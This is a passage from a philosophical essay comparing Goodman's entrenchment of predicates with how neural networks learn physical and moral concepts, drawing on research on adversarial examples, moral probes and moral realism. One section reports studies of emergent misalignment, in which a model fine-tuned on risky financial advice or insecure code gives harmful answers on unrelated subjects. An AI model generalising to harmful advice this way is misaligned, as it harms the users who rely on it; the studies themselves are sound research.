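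Frequency in the training data also affects which representations form inside a model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For some relations, a single linear formula approximates how the model gets from one term to the other, and editing the model's internal numbers with that formula changes its answer from one capital to another. The quality of the formula had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the paired terms occurred together in training. A good formula consistently appeared once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times in one model, 2,000 in another and 4,000 in the smallest, whether the pairs reached that count early or late in training.

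Correlations leave room for other explanations, since common facts may also be easier to represent. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) provides causal evidence about grammar. English speakers say "explain it to me" and avoid "explain me it", and one theory is that they learn to avoid the second form by hearing the first so often. The researchers fine-tuned a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. When they made the conventional forms more frequent, the model avoided the alternatives more. This closely resembles Goodman's rule that a well-entrenched hypothesis overrides a conflicting one.

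Frequency in a text differs from entrenchment because a word count includes every mention, while Goodman counts only projective uses. Frequency may also have little to do with human habits. A collection of photographs contains many green leaves partly because people like to photograph trees, but also because there are many green leaves.

### Preferences built into the network

The small network for cruel messages shows how a training method can break a tie by itself. Suppose both weights start at zero and training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. The two features are equal in every training message, so the two weights grow at the same rate. If training stops when they add up to 4, each weight is 2, as in the last row of the table.

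Now suppose the programmer records an insult as 3 instead of 1. The weight on insults then grows three times as fast, and the network multiplies it by an input three times as large, so insults contribute nine times as much to the score as intent does. If training stops at the same loss as before, the probability of "cruel" for the polite letter drops from 0.50 to 0.17. The drop comes only from the scale of one input, since the messages and their labels are the same and nobody has used any predicate more often.

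Real networks have many such leanings. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on one of them, a tendency to learn the simplest features that serve the task. Goodman's symmetry also applies here, because what counts as simple depends on the language of description. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that any set of prior preferences can be described as a preference for simplicity if one chooses a suitable code. But a network's design is set before training begins, and that design favours some features whichever language people use to describe it.

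### Predictive features that people do not recognise

Image networks learn some predicates that people have no record of using. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In one famous case, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda led a network to label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although people could see no difference. Many researchers assumed that such errors came from accidental noise in the training set.

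Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested a different explanation. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, altered each one slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen new class, and labelled it with that class. The resulting training set looks wrong to a person, since it contains, for instance, obvious dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. They repeated the experiment with part of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

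| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relies on what people can see will call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The network must therefore have relied on features that people do not notice, and these worked on new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues explain that minimising the loss makes "no distinction" between these features and ones such as a tail or ears, because it favours features only for how well they predict the label.

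Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects these results to Goodman. If such features support successful predictions, they may be projectible even though people have never projected them. He asks whether they are real aspects of the things in the photographs or artefacts of the method, like the flare that a camera lens adds to a picture. Artefacts can also be useful for prediction, so success on new photographs doesn't show which of the two these features are.

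Crawford and colleagues found that these features explain only some adversarial examples. After repeating the experiment with similar results, they trained extra networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some altered photographs misled one network but not the others. When the researchers made such photographs deliberately and then cropped, rotated or recoloured them at random, about 86% went back to their original label. Photographs altered in the usual way kept their false label about 95% of the time. So some errors come from flaws particular to one network, and others from features that several independently trained networks share.

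Human practice determined what the networks had to predict, since people decided that they should sort photographs into cats, dogs and ships, but it did not determine which features they used to do so. A follower of Goodman could reply that entrenchment belongs to classes, and that the faint features pick out cats, which people have made predictions about for millennia. The reply is right about the labels, but an altered photograph of a dog has the faint features of a cat, so the class of things with those features is not the class of cats. Ilyas and colleagues think that anyone who wants networks to rely on features that people understand will have to build human preferences into training. For these physical predicates, then, Step 3 is false if "entrenchment" means a record of human use.

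### Moral concepts inside language models

Language models learn moral distinctions without anyone labelling their training text for morality, even though no camera records cruelty directly. Researchers often study this with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that they train on a model's internal numbers. If the probe can pick out the sentences about unfairness, those numbers contain information that distinguishes these sentences from others.

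Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes, one for each category of a theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned from pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar length, grammar and topic. At its best layer, each probe classified every new sentence correctly, though the test sets were small.

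Each probe also defines a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures their similarity, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The average cosine was 0.26 for the six moral concepts and 0.013 for six others, such as tense and grammaticality. The moral concepts therefore shared a component but remained distinct. The shared component appeared within the first few thousand steps of training. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this arrangement to the statistics of the text. But moral sentences tend to be emotional, and he did not test whether emotion accounts for what the six directions share.

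In this argument, a model has learned a predicate only if its later layers use the pattern, so a successful probe doesn't prove that it has learned one. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the same point about probes in general, since a model may contain information that it doesn't use in its predictions. To find out whether a model uses a pattern, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the output changes.

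Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* with seven models, each before and after the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, making 14 in all. For each of five moral concepts, they found a direction that separates scenarios involving it from other scenarios. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled, using breaches of social convention as a comparison. All five directions separated the posts in all seven models trained only on next-word prediction, although in some cases only slightly better than chance. Adding a direction to a model's internal numbers shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The shift was nearly proportional to the amount added or subtracted for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concept. The models therefore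 use these patterns, at least when they answer such questions.

The additional training changed the patterns without creating them. In one of Meta's Llama models, it made the care direction separate the posts more clearly, while in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, it weakened all five directions. So moral predicates go through at least two rounds of human selection, first when ordinary writers supply the text and later when a company's staff decide which answers to reward. The second round could also alter a model's physical predicates, but developers have more reason to aim it at moral ones.

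### When bad advice on one subject spreads

Fine-tuning can show which of two moral generalisations a model makes when its examples fit both. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on risky financial advice and then asked it about other subjects. The share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect, which they called *emergent misalignment*, by training models on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code.

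The rules "give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice about money and helpful advice about everything else" fit the financial examples equally well. The second rule changes at a boundary, much as "grue" does. The model moved partway towards the first, broader rule, even though its earlier training had favoured helpful answers on every subject.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to get the narrower result by varying the training schedule, but found no strong case in which a model fitted the narrow examples equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. They could also use the model's internal numbers from before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. The failed search doesn't prove that no narrow solution exists, but the successful predictions suggest that what a model has already learned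 helps determine how it generalises next. This is the closest thing in these experiments to a network having its own entrenched predicates.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have found emergent misalignment in many families and sizes of model, but its explanation is still in dispute. The measured size of the effect changes when different judges score the same answers, and the usual scores don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it was very sensitive to small details of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure the misaligned models almost immediately, but the cure depended largely on the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. A network that seems to project "harmful" may therefore be partly projecting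 a trivial feature such as length.

### How literally a network's predicates are entrenched

Network designers usually keep an architecture or a training method because it worked on earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that people commonly justify a learning bias by its past successes, but they argue that these successes cannot be the ultimate justification.

They imagine creatures that each turn any number from 0 to 18 into another number in the same range. A creature survives a test only if it returns the number it received. After tests with 4, 8 and 11, one survivor may be a creature that always returns its input, so it answers 0 when given 0. Another may follow the rule *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), modulo 19, which gives the right answers for 4, 8 and 11 but turns 0 into 9. If the original population contained every possible rule equally often, only 1 in 19 survivors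 will pass a fourth test with a new number. Selection by past success helps with new cases only if the population already leaned towards suitable rules. The same reasoning applies to a designer who chooses among learning methods by their results on past problems.

This matters for Step 3 because it means a record of success can't select a learner's first generalisations. Something else must favour some rules before there is any record.

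Once training has begun, "entrenched" describes a network's predicates more accurately. A language model makes a prediction at every word, and training strengthens whatever reduced its errors. By the time someone fine-tunes it, the model has made many predictions, and these seem to affect which new generalisation it makes. But in Goodman's theory a predicate gains entrenchment whenever people project it, whereas a pattern in a network gains strength because it reduced error, so the data affect every step.

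Step 3 is therefore true only in the looser sense that something besides the training data must help select a network's physical predicates. Human practice often does this, but the scale of an input or the design of a network may also do it. So it doesn't follow directly that practice makes those predicates what they are.

Moral and physical predicates are selected most similarly in language models, where both come mainly from human text and both probably depend on frequency. But nobody seems to have made the comparison that Step 4 needs, even for language models. Merullo and colleagues counted only factual relations, and Reblitz-Richardson compared moral concepts with features such as tense, not with physical predicates such as "metallic". The similarity is much weaker between an image network's "round", which depends on the shapes in the photographs, and a language model's "cruel", which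 the model can learn only from what people have written or from the answers they reward.

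## Whether moral predicates are projected in Goodman's sense

Step 4 assumes that people project moral predicates. In Goodman's theory, only inductions from examined cases to unexamined ones add to a predicate's entrenchment, and much moral talk doesn't look like induction. Someone who shouts "That's cruel!" at a man kicking a dog isn't predicting anything. If people rarely project moral words, entrenchment can't explain why we have these words and not others.

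### Predictions and verdicts

People do make some predictions with moral words. "Unjust regimes provoke revolt" and "dogs with cruel owners flinch at a raised hand" both cover cases that nobody has examined yet. In each, a moral term picks out the cases, and observation can settle whether the rest of the hypothesis is true of them. Goodman compares the past projections of subject terms as well as predicate terms, so predictions like these help to entrench "unjust" and "cruel".

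A verdict applies a moral term to a new case. Someone who has judged many acts of torture to be wrong hears of another and concludes that it is wrong too. This looks like an induction, and a verdict can even violate a general hypothesis. In *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Gilbert Harman considers the principle that, if the choice is between five people living and one living, we should always save the five. A doctor who can save either five emergency patients or a sixth who needs all her attention seems right to save the five. But suppose five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man in Room 306 has come in for tests. The principle implies that the doctor should cut him up for his organs, which seems wrong. In Goodman's vocabulary, the emergency case supports the principle and the case of the man in Room 306 violates it.

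It is hard to say what counts as examining a moral case. People find out whether an emerald is green by looking at it, but readers find out whether it would be wrong to cut up the man in Room 306 by consulting their moral convictions, even if the case never happened. Physicists also test hypotheses against imagined cases, as Harman notes, using a sense of what should happen that they have acquired by working with their theories, but they can then do the experiment.

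One can also predict verdicts. An anthropologist who has lived in a village for years may know exactly what the villagers will condemn, without agreeing with them. Her predictions are ordinary inductions that project the predicate "act that these people condemn". Since entrenchment belongs to the class a predicate picks out, these predictions would add to the entrenchment of "wrong" only if the villagers condemned all wrong acts and no others.

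### Harman's challenge

Harman asks us to imagine turning a corner and seeing children pour petrol on a cat and set it on fire. We see at once that this is wrong. He compares this with a physicist who sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Both judgments are immediate and depend on what the observer has learned.

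To explain why the physicist had her thought, it is reasonable to assume that there was a proton, because it caused the trail she saw. If her training alone explained the thought equally well, her having it would be no evidence of a proton. To explain why the witness thought that burning the cat was wrong, we need to mention the children, the fire and the witness's moral upbringing, but the further assumption that the act really was wrong seems to add nothing. Even if the children burned the cat "because it was wrong", they were presumably moved by their belief that it was wrong.

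Harman allows that a moral principle may explain why the burning *is* wrong, but claims that it doesn't explain why anyone *thinks* so. He draws the same contrast between morality and mathematics. Nobody can perceive the number 12, but scientists need arithmetic to explain what they observe, so observation supports arithmetic indirectly. Harman was not a sceptic about morality, however. As Cline (2015) points out in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, he answered his own challenge by identifying moral properties with descriptive ones that do explain things.

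Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare object that Harman wrongly expects a hypothesis to explain the evidence for it. Staying in the sun too long today is good evidence of sunburn tomorrow, even though the sunburn doesn't explain why someone stayed in the sun. Under Goodman's rules, too, positive cases can support a hypothesis that doesn't explain them, so Harman's challenge doesn't show that moral predicates are unprojectible. But it suggests a related problem. If an act's wrongness makes no difference to what anyone observes, it is hard to see how an observation could count *against* a moral hypothesis.

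### Moral facts in explanations

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts explain many things. He proposed the test that if an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would still have obtained if the assumption had been false. A handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) applies the test to several of his examples. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the Holocaust. If slavery had been a less bad institution, the American movement against it would have grown more slowly. If the children had not been acting wrongly, they would have been doing something else to the cat, such as washing it, and the witness would not have condemned them.

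Another example concerns the Donner Party, migrants trapped in the Sierra Nevada. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) recounts that a midshipman named Woodworth was supposed to lead their rescue but spent his time arranging his own comforts. Sturgeon accepts the explanation that he did this because he was "no damn good".

Harman may instead have been asking what the witness would have thought if the children had done exactly what they did, and the cat had suffered exactly as much, but the act had somehow not been wrong. The witness would still have condemned it. Sturgeon grants this but answers that the same is true of the physicist. If her theory were badly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still have thought she saw a proton. He concludes that moral and physical facts both pass the test on the first reading and fail it on the second.

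The two cases are less alike than this suggests. The physicist's theory also predicts how the trail will bend in a magnetic field and how far the particle will travel. If the theory is wildly wrong about protons, it will probably fail somewhere. Sturgeon doesn't say in his reply where a wildly wrong morality would fail.

Leiter (2001) objects that relevance isn't enough for realists, because moral facts would have to figure in the *best* explanation of what we observe. According to Cline, Leiter thinks that perceived honesty explains trust better than honesty does, and that calling Hitler depraved merely restates what needs explaining. The point about perception doesn't always hold, because injustice may provoke violence even among people who have no concept of justice, as Sinclair (2011) observes in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*.

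Sinclair also describes how a moral explanation can be more informative than a more detailed one. If a glass container cracks because the liquid inside is at 100°C, particular molecules did the damage, but others would have done it at the same temperature. We learn this from an explanation that mentions the temperature but not from a list of the molecules. David Brink argued similarly that racial oppression explains the unrest in apartheid South Africa better than the particular laws do, because somewhat different laws would also have been oppressive and caused unrest. Sinclair accepts that such explanations can be good but denies that they establish moral realism. The argument here needs only that they can be good, since Goodman's question is which predicates we may project, whatever they stand for.

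Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the most detailed account of how moral facts might affect us. He sets two conditions for believing in a kind of fact on explanatory grounds. The facts must be independent of whether we believe in them, and they must affect us in ways that can shape what we think and do. He begins with what is good for one person. Lonnie feels ill on a trip abroad and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated. The milk makes him worse. Later he drinks several bottles of 7-Up because the brand is familiar, and he recovers. After more trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks when he feels ill. What was good for Lonnie has changed what he wants, although he never formed a theory about it.

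Railton then extends the account to societies. He measures moral rightness by what people would rationally approve if they were fully informed and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. A society that discounts the interests of some group falls short of this standard and creates a potential for unrest. This can happen even if all its members believe it is just, because morale and the authorities' effectiveness may decline before anyone's beliefs change. Protest can then push the society to give more weight to the interests it had discounted.

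"Unjust regimes provoke revolt" is therefore a genuine projection, but a heavily qualified one. Railton says unrest may not appear if the group is scattered or repressed, or if its upbringing has kept it from wanting what is in its interests. Slavery on New World plantations, for example, lasted for hundreds of years. To test the hypothesis, one must say in advance when injustice should lead to unrest, and Railton thinks social historians have begun to do so. Medical hypotheses often need similar qualifications, so the need for them alone doesn't set moral predictions apart from medical ones.

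### A moral counterpart of grue

Moral verdicts are harder to compare with physical predictions, and a moral version of Goodman's example shows why. An act is *grong* if someone examines it before 2030 and it is wrong, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is not wrong. As with grue, no act changes its nature when the date arrives.

The hypotheses "Burning a cat for fun is always wrong" and "Burning a cat for fun is always grong" both fit every case examined so far. They conflict over a burning in 2031, since that burning would be grong only if it were not wrong.

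Looking at an emerald is enough to test a prediction about its colour. A person who accepted the grue hypothesis would expect an emerald first dug up in 2031 to be blue, but would find it green. He would have to admit, in his own vocabulary, that it is bleen.

In the case of the cat, the two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything that a witness could see or hear and that a camera or a vet could record. Most witnesses would say that the burning was wrong, which would violate the grong hypothesis. But someone who projected "grong" would say that it was not wrong, nothing he saw would surprise him, and only other people's verdicts would count against his.

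Under Goodman's rules, we discard hypotheses that observations have violated before we compare how entrenched their predicates are. For physical predicates, the evidence used at this stage doesn't depend on which predicate the observer prefers, but for "wrong" the only evidence seems to be further uses of the word whose projection is in question.

Goodman needs entrenchment for physical predicates too, because some rivals to "green" always survive observation. But observation can rule out rivals whose switch date has passed. Projecting a version of "grue" that switched in 2000 implies that emeralds first examined since then are blue, and jewellers have seen many green ones. Projecting a version of "grong" that switched in 2000 implies that cruelties first examined since then were not wrong. We reject this just as firmly, but we do so because we have gone on condemning cruelty.

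Sturgeon's test can't separate "wrong" from "grong" either. Every act examined so far is wrong if and only if it is grong, so we can equally say that the witness would not have condemned the children's act if it had not been grong. The test shows that our condemnation responds to something about the act, but it doesn't show whether we should project "wrong" or "grong" to later acts, any more than it would for "green" and "grue".

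### Whether looking differs from judging

A defender of parity may reply that looking at an emerald also involves a verdict. Harman himself insists that there are no pure observations. To see that children are burning a cat, one must know something about children, cats and fire. Harman holds that someone with moral views can perceive wrongness just as directly, and that moral claims are no different from other theoretical claims in this respect.

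This is right about how people describe what they see, but it doesn't follow that their theories determine what they will see. Someone who expects a blue emerald in 2031 will still see a green one. As Railton puts it, reality can make itself felt "without the permission of our conceptual scheme".

Moral reactions sometimes resist theory as well. A man who has always defended flogging may watch a flogging and find he can no longer believe it is right. Harman allows for this when he says that people sometimes revise their moral principles to fit their immediate judgments. But the resistance came from the man's own sensibility, and a spectator with a harsher upbringing might not have felt it.

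Health is a case between the two. Bloomfield (1997), in *Of Goodness and Healthiness*, argues that goodness and health have the same standing. Health can't be seen under a microscope, and experienced doctors often recognise it without being able to say how, much as people recognise cruelty. Yet health is not a convention. If everyone agreed to change the rules of table manners, an impolite guest could become polite, but no agreement could make someone having a heart attack healthy. Suppose a gerrymandered version of "healthy" applied to healthy people before 2030 and unhealthy people afterwards. It would apply to a patient having a heart attack in 2031, but his death would be evidence against the prediction that he was well. To complete the comparison, one would need to find something that reveals mistakes about wrongness as death reveals mistakes about health.

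The observable consequences of wrongdoing are the obvious candidate. Suppose that wrong acts provoke resentment and other acts generally do not. Then the grong hypothesis seems to predict that nobody will resent the cat-burning of 2031, and an angry neighbour would refute it. But the neighbour's anger refutes it only in combination with the claim that *wrong* acts provoke resentment. A speaker who projects "grong" everywhere would instead say that *grong* acts provoke resentment, which fits all the evidence before 2030 equally well. The two complete theories compare like this:

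| | Ordinary theory | Grong theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burning a cat for fun | always wrong | always grong |
| Feeding a stray cat | never wrong | never grong |
| Acts that provoke resentment | wrong acts | grong acts |
| A burning first examined in 2031 | wrong, and resented | not wrong, but resented |
| A feeding first examined in 2031 | not wrong, and not resented | wrong, but not resented |

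Although the theories disagree about the morality of every act first examined after 2030, they predict the same resentment in every case. Observing the consequences of acts therefore could not decide between them.

One can try the same trick with colours. Suppose that emeralds are grue and sapphires bleen, and that grue things reflect green light and bleen things reflect blue light. This theory also correctly predicts what light every stone will reflect. But it implies that emeralds first examined in 2031 are blue things that reflect green light and look green to everybody, which is barely intelligible because being blue is too closely connected with how a thing looks and what light it reflects. By contrast, it makes sense to say that people resent an act that isn't wrong, as often happens to reformers.

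The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Moral Naturalism* describes an argument by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons that helps to explain the difference. If H₂O regulates our use of the word "water", nobody who understands the word can sensibly ask whether H₂O is water. But if some natural property regulates our use of "good", we can still ask whether things with that property are good, because we can imagine a society whose use of the word responds to the wrong things.

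Railton's theory would close this gap if it were true. Suppose that injustice *is* a failure to give everyone's interests equal weight. Then a regime that discounts a group's interests in 2031 is unjust, just as a stone that reflects green light is green. The grong theory would get a natural fact wrong, and historians could discover the mistake without first making a moral judgment. Boyd's account of moral kinds would have a similar effect. So whether observation can refute a moral hypothesis depends on whether some identity of this kind holds. The resentment in the table can't establish such an identity, because both theories predict it.

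### Whether wrong acts share a pattern

People learn "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, often in agreement with one another. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith used this fact in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) to argue that wrong acts must have something descriptive in common.

They begin with how our moral judgments change as we find out more about an act. We learn that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We then learn that she did it to save a life, and change our minds. When we hear that many more people died as a result, we return to our original judgment. Two acts with exactly the same description could not differ in wrongness, so in principle there is a list, perhaps infinite, of all the descriptions that make an act wrong. If these descriptions had nothing in common, a child who had met a few dozen of them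 would have no basis for recognising the next. Since children do learn the word "wrong", there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

Their opponents are particularists, who think that good moral judgment doesn't depend on principles. Some hold that wrong acts are "shapeless", meaning no descriptive pattern unites them. John McDowell argued in 1981 that an outsider who didn't understand a community's moral concerns might be unable to predict how it would apply a moral term to new cases. Members of the community see the cases as alike because they care about the same things. McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. Any set of examples can be continued in a deviant way, and we continue as we do because we share certain responses, with no further rule to guide us.

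Jonathan Dancy argues against patterns on the ground that a reason for something in one situation can be a reason against it in another. The pleasure an act would give is usually a reason in its favour, but the pleasure a crowd takes in a hanging makes the hanging worse. He finds the same variation in reasons for ordinary beliefs. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue.

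Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication* concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith offer no compelling argument against shapelessness. A milder particularism avoids much of the dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible form of particularism may allow that some moral principles exist and deny only that moral thought depends on an adequate supply of them.

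Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that a finite mind can't extend an arbitrary list. But McDowell can answer that what wrong acts have in common is partly their effect on people with certain concerns. Similarly, surfaces that reflect quite different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same shade of green, and what unites them is their effect on eyes like ours. So depending on human responses would not set "wrong" apart from "green". A pattern in those responses may also be enough to explain how a language model can learn moral distinctions, since the people who wrote its training text had already responded to the acts they described.

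Whichever side is right, we still would not know which predicate to project. Suppose wrong acts share a descriptive pattern, *P*. Then grong acts share one as well, since they have *P* if someone examines them before 2030 and lack it otherwise. A child could learn this pattern too, and every example she has met fits both patterns. The argument shows that she must have picked up some pattern, but either entrenchment or a shared sensibility is still needed to single out *P*.

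### "Cruel" and "wrong"

Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "kind" and "honest" *thick* because they seem to both describe and evaluate a thing. "Wrong" and "good" are *thin* because they evaluate a thing but describe very little about it. The most convincing moral predictions use thick terms.

Cline shows this by comparing explanations. Saying that Mother Teresa won the Nobel Peace Prize for her selfless charity is more informative than saying she won it for her goodness, because a person can be very good without being a likely winner. If we knew only that Woodworth was no good, we couldn't tell whether to expect bank robbery or bad manners. His cowardice and selfishness explain much better why he neglected the rescue. Brink had suggested that if we know Zenobia is good, and that good people tend to keep costly promises, we can predict that she will keep one. Cline answers that "trustworthy"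 supports the prediction better, since some good people are less trustworthy than others.

Like "blue", "cruel" also does well in the test that "wrong" seemed to fail. A variant of "cruel" could apply to cruel acts examined before 2030 and to kind ones first examined later. Everything a certain owner has done to his dogs so far has been cruel, so the variant fits his acts too. Anyone who projected the variant would expect him to treat the dogs kindly in 2031, and their injuries would show that this was false. One can't save the prediction by claiming that beating dogs for fun will then be kind, because cruelty is too closely tied to inflicting suffering.

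But perhaps only the descriptive side of "cruel" passes. Cline relies on Pekka Väyrynen's theory that thick terms don't contain an evaluation in their meaning. Speakers convey one because they share an outlook with their audience. If someone denies that Madonna's stage show is lewd, he is disputing how explicit it is, and he may still agree that lewd shows are bad. Similarly, if lewd behaviour on stage explains the singer Jim Morrison's arrest in 1969, it does so equally well whether or not lewdness is bad. On this theory, someone who saw nothing wrong with cruelty could project "cruel" as successfully as anyone else.

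Cline admits that the theory is controversial. Philosophers who think that description and evaluation are inseparable in thick terms can say that only people who understand why cruelty is bad will reliably recognise new instances of it. But even if they are right, the dogs' injuries confirm that the owner is cruel without confirming that he deserves condemnation.

How entrenched "wrong" is depends heavily on whether verdicts count as projections. If they do, "wrong" has an enormous record of projection and "grong" has none, so Goodman's rules easily favour "wrong". But entrenchment alone then decides between them, because the only cases that could violate a hypothesis about wrongness are verdicts. If verdicts don't count, "wrong" has a much smaller record, made up largely of predictions that "selfish" or "dishonest" would support better. Either way, unless an identity such as Railton's is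 true, someone who trusts "green" but suspects that "wrong" is a human artefact can point to a real difference between the two predicates.

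## Two kinds of mind-dependence: what is true and which concepts to use

Suppose entrenchment does select both the physical and the moral predicates that a network learns. Step 5 concludes that these predicates are equally mind-dependent. But entrenchment directly affects only which concepts we use, not whether our judgments are true.

### True judgments in the wrong concepts

Dasgupta separates truth from the choice of concepts with an example from football. A striker is offside, roughly, if she is closer to the opponents' goal than their second-last player when a teammate passes to her. Whether she is offside depends only on where the players are, not on anyone's tastes or wishes. But people invented the offside rule and have changed it. The 1866 rule used the third-last opponent instead. Nothing in the world makes the modern rule the correct one, and we use it because we enjoy the game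 that results. The players of 1866 made no factual mistake by using a different rule, and neither do people who play basketball.

Dasgupta therefore evaluates a judgment by whether it is true and whether it "fits", meaning that it uses the right concepts. A judgment is *alethically* objective if its truth doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, and *conceptually* objective if its fit doesn't. "The striker is offside" is alethically objective but conceptually subjective. "Electrons are negatively charged" seems objective in both ways, because electrons and charge seem to be categories that exist whether or not anyone recognises them.

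A judgment can also be true without fitting. Dasgupta sets the date in the definition of "grue" at 2050 and defines a *gremerald* as an emerald first observed before 2050 or a sapphire not first observed before then. If all emeralds are green and all sapphires blue, then all gremeralds are grue. A geologist who reported this would be right, but she would have organised her research around the wrong concepts. A judgment can also use the right concepts and be false, as "No emerald is green" does.

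### What entrenchment leaves open

On Goodman's theory, use makes a category right, so what people have done explains why "green" fits and "grue" doesn't, just as what players enjoy explains why the modern offside rule fits. But emeralds would still have been green if our ancestors had always projected "grue". Sider makes the same point about cats, which would still have had four legs if we had used "cat" to mean ostrich. Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, applies it to physics. If people swapped the meanings of the numerals 2 and 3, the formula *E* = *mc*² would express something false, but this doesn't make the relation between energy and mass depend on us. Likewise, training may explain why a network uses the predicate "metallic" to sort photographs, but it doesn't make a spoon metallic.

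Opponents of moral realism usually claim that moral *truth* depends on us. A simple subjectivist thinks that an act is wrong because people disapprove of it. On her view, if everyone came to enjoy watching cats burn, burning them would stop being wrong, just as a diamond would stop being worth $1,000 if nobody wanted it. A concept's entrenchment is no evidence of whether truths stated with it depend on us in this way. People have projected both "expensive" and "conducts electricity" countless times, yet what people will pay for something affects only whether it is expensive, not whether it conducts electricity. Step 5 therefore fails as it stands, because a subjectivist can agree that physical and moral concepts are on a par, since both owe their standing to practice, and still insist that only moral truths depend on our attitudes.

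Parity about concepts is still useful against some critics. Williamson discusses a theory on which a community's attitudes determine which natural property its word "good" refers to, so a community with different attitudes from ours might use "good" for a different property. Once the word has its meaning, whether something has the property doesn't depend on attitudes. Sharon Street refuses to call this theory realist, because no standard independent of both communities' attitudes makes one sense of "good" better than the other.

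Williamson replies that one could say something similar about "water". On an imaginary planet where the clear liquid in the lakes has a different chemical composition, people might use "water" for that liquid. No standard independent of the two environments makes our use better than theirs, but water is still objectively H₂O. In Dasgupta's terms, Street's complaint is about fit. If Goodman is right, practice also determines which physical concepts fit, so the complaint applies to physics as well. The parity argument therefore works against a critic who objects only that our moral concepts are *ours*, but not yet against the subjectivist.

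### From "green" to "conducts electricity"

"Green" is a poor example of a physical predicate, because colour may depend on perceivers. On one theory, to be green is to look green to typical human beings in certain conditions. The truth of "emeralds are green" would then depend on human eyes, and emeralds might not have been green if our eyes had been different. Dasgupta counts this as alethic subjectivity, though a milder kind than that of "the salt is to the right of the pepper", which depends on where a particular person is sitting.

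Colour concepts may also be local to creatures like us. Bernard Williams described an "absolute conception" of the world as one that any investigators might reach, however different from us. He excluded the judgment that grass is green because not every competent observer would have the concept "green". Dasgupta reads this as a point about fit, not truth.

Philosophers have nevertheless often used colour to defend the objectivity of morality. Cowie and Rowland's *Introduction* to a collection on companions-in-guilt arguments describes McDowell's comparison of values with colours. Colours depend on human sensibility, but a rose isn't blue just because someone thinks it is, so a judgment can depend on our sensibility and still be correct or incorrect. Simon Blackburn and Crispin Wright found the comparison strained. One difference is that moral properties are normative and colours are not.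 Even if the comparison works, it gives little support to moral realism. If wrongness is as objective as greenness, an individual can be mistaken about it, but a subjectivist who appeals to the responses of a whole community can accept that.

Gideon Rosen argued that something can depend on people's responses and still be objective. Dunaway, in *Realism and Objectivity*, explains the argument with the example of constitutional law. Suppose that a law is constitutional if and only if the Supreme Court would judge it so after investigating. How the justices would respond to a law is as objective a fact as whether a mouse would run from a cat, so constitutionality seems to be objective too. Dunaway points out that this requires a substantive further premise, that if it is an objective fact that something depends on responses, then the thing itself is objective. With this premise, wrongness would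 be objective even if it were nothing more than disapproval, so anyone trying to distinguish moral realism from subjectivism can't rely on the premise.

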